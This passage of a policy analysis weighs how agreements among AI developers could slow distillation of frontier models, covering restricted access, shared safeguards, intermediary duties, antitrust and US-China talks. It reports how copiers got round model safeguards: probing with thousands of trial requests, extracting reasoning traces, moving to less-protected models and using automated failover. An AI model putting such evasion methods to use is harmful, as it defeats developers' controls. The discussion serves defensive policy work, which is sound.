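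These forecasts are uncertain, and losing access could push Chinese developers to become independent sooner, as ByteDance is trying to do. Still, distillation can only copy what someone else has already built. It is a serious problem for a pledge on weights, a smaller one for a pledge on deployment, and a minor one for a pledge on training, where the main threat is independent research.

### A weaker copy

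A withheld model may also remain better than its copies at the most dangerous tasks. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on the general index that Raschka uses, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it performed "significantly below" the newest frontier models in hacking tests by the British and American governments. The Decoder adds that Kimi K3 could not complete the hardest stages of a test built from 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine, although it did better than GLM-5.2.

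If copies are usually weaker in this way, the pledge delays the spread of the dangerous capability for longer than the average lag suggests. The extra time would be useful, particularly if the developer gave defenders early access to the stronger model. This benefit may not last, because AISI found that the lag on cyber tasks had shrunk since 2025. AISI also warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

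The argument that the original is safer is less convincing. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 helped the testers develop exploits and carry out attacks without objection, and The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a similar weakness in GLM-5.2. Good safeguards on a closed model protect people only from misuse of that model. An attacker whom Claude refuses can download Kimi instead, so once the lag has passed, the pledge protects only against misuse of capabilities that Kimi still lacks.

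Low prices can reduce even that protection. AISI calculates that one long run of its network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. V4-Pro got less far on average, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs could make up for a low success rate on a step, but only if the model can sometimes complete it.

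## What would a restraint agreement need to cover besides weights?

To delay copies for longer than a pledge on weights alone, an agreement would need to specify who can buy the leading models' answers and how well each seller must protect them. It would also need incentives or penalties for developers who would rather not join.

### Limiting who may use the strongest models

The most direct term would restrict each new model to customers the seller has vetted, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil either model, although it detected campaigns by seven Chinese developers against its generally available models. The NSA, CISA and FBI say Moonshot took significant data from Fable 5, a more constrained model that Anthropic sold to the public.

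This is what we would expect if restricting access worked, but there are other explanations. Copiers could easily reach Anthropic's Opus models, which student models could still learn a lot from, so they had less reason to seek out Mythos. Anthropic can also report only the attempts it recognised. If an employee of a Mythos partner had sold records of the partner's conversations, the traffic would have looked like the partner's normal work. The observation covers at most five months for Mythos Preview and fewer for Mythos 5. If every seller restricted its best models at once, copiers would have much more reason to bribe a partner's staff or steal their passwords, and nobody has seen how well restricted access would work under those conditions.

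Restricting access costs the seller revenue and keeps honest customers from using the model. In February, Lambert doubted in Interconnects that any leading laboratory would give up its API. Since then, developers have held back particular models while still selling others. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports, for example, that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the US government's request. A temporary limit on the newest models is therefore a more realistic term for an agreement than an end to API sales.

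Every seller of a comparable model would have to accept the limit, because a copier might need access to only one such model, as Just Security points out.

### The weakest model on sale

According to Anthropic, Zhipu wanted to improve GLM-5.3's hacking skills before releasing it. Its researchers used public records of software flaws to write "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to find hidden text. They first tried to collect solutions from Claude Fable, but Fable's safeguards against hacking made the results worse, and they eventually gave up. They then took solutions from another American developer's leading model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. Anthropic says Zhipu's employees chose these two models specifically because they judged the safeguards weaker.

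This is one case, and it comes from Anthropic, whose newest product it makes look good. The company does not name the other developer or explain how it knows the employees' reasons. But the account fits later reports that copiers moved from Anthropic to OpenAI and then to Google as each tightened its defences. The switch did not stop Zhipu. An American government body later rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work, though it might have been better still with Fable's answers.

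If copiers can switch this easily, the difficulty of copying depends on the least protected model that is good enough to teach them. In OpenAI's tests, attempts to extract a reasoning trace succeeded 22.9% of the time against its old safeguards and 0.9% against its new ones, so a copier would need about four attempts per trace against the old safeguards and about 110 against the new. If two sellers have reached the lower rate and a third has not, copiers will go to the third and pay for four attempts per trace. Further improvements by the first two would not raise that cost, but bringing the third up to their level would multiply it by about 25.

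Opus 4.6 was an older model from the same company as Fable, so common safeguards would have to cover every sufficiently capable model still on sale. They would also have to address copying directly, because the safeguards that hindered Zhipu were meant to block help with hacking, and a developer who wanted to copy ordinary programming skill might never have triggered them.

An agreement could set a maximum success rate for extraction attempts and have an outside body test each model against it. The tests would need to change often, because a seller that prepared only for last year's test could pass and still be easy to copy from. Anthropic describes a developer that sent over 12,000 trial requests, each using a different technique, and then built a larger campaign on the few that worked.

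Common safeguards would also make mistakes more harmful to honest customers. If one seller wrongly blocks a security researcher, the researcher can now try another, but might find the same filter everywhere if all sellers adopted the same standard. Smaller sellers would find the testing harder to afford than larger ones.

### Duties on clouds, aggregators and resellers

The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese developers use automated failover, which moves requests to another route when a seller blocks one. Rules that covered only model developers would therefore leave routes through cloud platforms and aggregators open.

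Members could agree to supply only intermediaries that verify their customers and attach a fixed code to each customer's requests. The code would let the model's developer see that 40 apparently separate accounts belonged to one company without revealing the company's name, which an aggregator may want to keep from a potential competitor. The intermediaries could also promise not to sell stored conversations without the users' consent, which would restrict the trade in logs that SenseTime allegedly used.

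These duties would impose checks on many software companies that use aggregators only to compare models. They would also probably send more copiers to transfer stations, so members would still have to find and ban the accounts that supply those stations. Anthropic claims that MiniMax owns a station through a shell company, so the agreement could also make each member responsible for the companies it controls.

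### What sellers may tell each other

Zhipu's campaign shows why sellers would want to share information with each other. One American company received the hacking problems and Anthropic received that company's answers for grading, so neither could see the whole campaign from its own traffic.

CNAS has suggested that companies share signs of suspicious accounts, the networks they use, their patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts, according to Just Security. Hashing turns a text into a short code from which the text can't easily be recovered. Two companies can compare codes to check whether they received the same prompt, without showing each other what their customers wrote. But changing a single word changes the code, so comparing hashed prompts alone would catch only careless copiers.

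AI companies already share some information through the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes an agreement that its member firms signed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The sharing is voluntary, and the members' lawyers helped define its scope, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and other security information in a way that complies with antitrust law. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* cited unnamed people who said the three companies were using the Forum to detect unauthorised distillation.

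The Forum's members seem to cooperate only on detecting distillation. Chris Meserole, its executive director, testified that, because of antitrust concerns, members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". The Forum also leaves out some sellers, including Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and all start-ups.

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Courts weigh the harm many such agreements do to competition against their benefits, but they treat some kinds as automatically illegal. Just Security warns that a joint decision to limit the release of new models could look like an agreement to restrict output, which may be automatically illegal. It adds that public safety arguments do poorly even when courts do weigh benefits. A joint pledge to withhold weights could raise the same question.

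Four members of Congress, two from each party, introduced a bill on 23 July to remove some of this risk. The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act would protect companies that share information about distillation by China and certain other countries, or about several other AI dangers. It would also protect companies that jointly delay developing or releasing models, if they notified the Justice Department first. A company that relied on the law would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only to reduce the listed risks. The Just Security article was written by people who helped develop the proposal, so it is not a neutral assessment.

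A statement from the antitrust agencies would be quicker. In 2014 they issued one on sharing cybersecurity information, but it could not prevent lawsuits by private companies or under state law. Congress passed a statute the following year. Until something similar happens for AI, sellers can probably warn each other about suspicious accounts more safely than they can agree to hold back a model.

### A promise not to distil

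Members could also promise not to train on the outputs of one another's closed models without permission. The agreement should not simply adopt the sellers' terms of use, because each seller could then add to the other members' obligations by rewriting its terms.

The agreement should name the closed models it covers and forbid training on their answers, verdicts or reconstructed reasoning, including material bought from a data vendor. It would still have to deal with second-hand copying, where a member trains on an outsider's open-weight model that itself learned from Claude. Allowing this could give the member some of Claude's skills indirectly, but banning it would force members to avoid many of the best free models. American officials have also left unclear when training on open-weight models is acceptable. The NSA, CISA and FBI list GPT-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled, though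 OpenAI gives away that model's weights.

An inspector could check the promise with provenance tests, but these tests make too many errors to justify a penalty on their own. A positive result could instead give the inspector the right to examine the developer's training data records, which members would agree to keep. A dishonest developer could falsify those records, though its engineers would have to keep quiet about it.

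Sellers could also check whether the accounts they had traced to a developer had stopped sending requests. Just Security proposes easing penalties on developers that make verifiable commitments to end their campaigns and dismantle the false accounts behind them. The accounts are easier to check than the training data, but a developer that closed one network might have moved to another or started buying logs.

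A promise not to distill closed models would have to bind American developers too, or it would confirm the Chinese government's complaint about double standards. Musk has admitted that xAI distilled OpenAI's models, so it is hard to argue that only Chinese companies would be giving something up.

Copiers would give up the most, however. Meserole testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and that distillation had helped cut the lead to between four and six months. Other causes contributed, and he represents the companies that complain of copying. But if distillation is worth even a few months, a copier will want something substantial in return for stopping.

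### Penalties, and pledges that lapse

Governments could penalize staying outside the agreement. Just Security proposes sanctions in stages, each stating what a developer must do to have them lifted. If the United States imposed its heaviest sanctions at once, it would have nothing worse to threaten. Just Security would also exempt talks on AI safety from the first export restrictions, so that listing a developer did not prevent the discussions an agreement would need.

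In November the Commerce Department put Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, on the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" of chip smuggling, which Alibaba denies, according to Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling*. Washington is evidently willing to list part of a large Chinese company. But each restriction it imposes on these companies for other reasons leaves it less to threaten them with over distillation. It also has a harder time offering to lift restrictions as a reward, because the other reasons for them would remain.

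The members could instead agree that their pledge lapses once a comparable open-weight model appears. They should not wait for proof that it is a copy, because that could take months and an independently built model would make their restraint just as pointless. They should, however, compare the models on the dangerous capability itself. Kimi K3 came close to the leading models on a general index but did much worse in government hacking tests, so a condition tied to the index could have freed members to publish models with hacking skills not yet available in public weights.

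If the condition let members publish only models no better than the outsider's, it would reduce safety very little. Ending the whole pledge would be a stronger threat, but it would not deter every copier. A developer that attracts users by offering the best free model would lose them if the leaders published something better, but one that mainly wanted the leaders' technology would welcome the release. A member that regretted joining would also have a reason to guard less carefully against distillation, since a successful copy would free it from its pledge.

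### When access is the reward

An agreement could let outsiders use the models whose weights its members withhold. In a 2025 paper on sharing AI's benefits, Claire Dennis and colleagues treat access to models as one option, alongside sharing resources such as computing power or sharing the money AI earns. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 contains a similar bargain, in which countries give up nuclear weapons and get help with peaceful nuclear technology. Such help can be misused. India, which never joined the treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

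With a closed model, the conflict between offering access and preventing copying is sharper, because honest customers use the same answers that a copier trains on. The further the model is ahead of the best open-weight one, the more valuable access becomes and the more a student model can learn from its answers. Access to a model no better than a free one would teach a copier nothing new, but no developer would withhold its own weights in exchange for it.

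In a 2022 paper on structured access, Toby Shevlane proposed that developers let people use powerful models through a service that controls what they can do. He recognised that developers must also stop users from reverse engineering the models. How well developers can do that depends on the kind of access they offer.

| Kind of access | What an honest member gets | What a copier can collect | Main drawback |
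|---|---|---|---|
| Metered API | Answers to almost any request, up to a quota | Answers and verdicts on prompts it chooses | A safe quota is too small for a company's work |
| Finished application | A product for a particular kind of work | Whatever the product shows its users | Members cannot build their own products on the model |
| Supervised use | Help with approved projects | Probably little, if the supervision is good | Slow, expensive and intrusive |

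A quota on API requests would be a poor compromise, because one high enough for a large company would hardly hinder a copier. If each of a company's 100 programmers ran a coding agent that made 960 requests a day, the company would make 96,000 exchanges a day. Within nine working days it would exceed the 800,000 samples DeepSeek used to train its small R1 models. A quota of 1,000 exchanges a day would slow a copier much more, but it would support only one agent. Even then, a copier could collect 59,000 exchanges in two months, the number of questions from which Muennighoff and colleagues selected their 1,000 training examples. Counting every exchange as a training example exaggerates the danger somewhat.

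A finished application gives the seller more control than an API, because it can limit the subjects covered and make it harder to send requests automatically. Lambert argues in Interconnects that developers will keep their models inside such products if distillation is an extreme risk. But copiers can distill from these products too, and the agencies say MiniMax did so with the programming tool Claude Code. An application that reads medical scans would expose far less of what copiers want than one that writes software.

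Under supervised use, the seller or a neutral operator would approve each project, keep records of it and check that the requests matched its purpose. A hospital studying cancer treatments has no obvious need to send a model 100,000 varied programming tasks, so a reviewer who knew the project could notice an attempt to copy the model that a filter on individual requests would miss.

Anthropic already favours something similar for advanced biology. It found researchers redesigning toxins for apparently medical purposes, and its classifier could not distinguish helpful from harmful intent. It concluded that the only safe way to offer such abilities is through programmes for trusted users, with checks on the users and their institutions and some storage of their records. It based this conclusion on a handful of cases and did not test whether supervision prevents distillation.

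Supervision would also require members to show their work to someone else. A Chinese laboratory might refuse to let an American company read its research, and a neutral operator would need permission to run the model on computers that the model's developer trusted. The arrangement would suit hospitals, universities and people who defend computer networks better than AI developers, who have the most to gain from copying. But then a country's hospitals would benefit while its developers had to accept the restraint. The country's government would probably have to join the agreement and persuade or compel the developers to comply.

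Paying a share of revenue would avoid the leak, since it gives the recipient no model outputs to train on. The recipient could still spend the money on chips and engineers, and a developer that wants to lead the field might not accept money as a substitute.

### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

American officials raised distillation with Chinese officials in Chengdu in July but got no commitments, and it has apparently not come up in the talks most likely to produce an agreement. The two sides also disagree about how much it matters. An American official said Washington considered it the main reason for China's progress, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several, according to The Straits Times.

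The AI dialogue that the US and China announced in September has dealt with other subjects. *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*, in The Business Times, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described plans for the two governments to notify each other of security incidents and agree on common threats, and that the US trade representative said export controls were not on the agenda for AI. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said in November that the governments also expected to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release.

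Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails", but jacquesthibs (2026) points out in *Trump on superintelligence* that China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Bessent also spoke of an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions, but no written statement mentions it. None of these accounts lists distillation or access to American models among the subjects discussed.

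An offer of access seems unlikely for now. Anthropic refuses to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, and Trump does not want to share the American lead with China, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Experts told VOA they did not expect the dialogue to cover technological cooperation. Exchanging test methods could still be useful, because parties to any pledge would need to agree on which models were capable enough to fall under it.

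Beijing might also restrict Chinese weights for its own reasons. On 16 October, its commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, some of them in AI, to its export controls, banning exports of 14 and requiring licences for the other 26. Companies must register exports of these technologies while the government considers the proposal, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). It is unclear what counts as exporting an AI model. Companies that license technology abroad must register, and the licence on an open-weight model usually covers foreign users, so Beijing could perhaps extend the rule to published weights. That could keep some strong Chinese models private even if their developers never joined a pledge, but Beijing could approve their release whenever it wanted the influence that free models bring.
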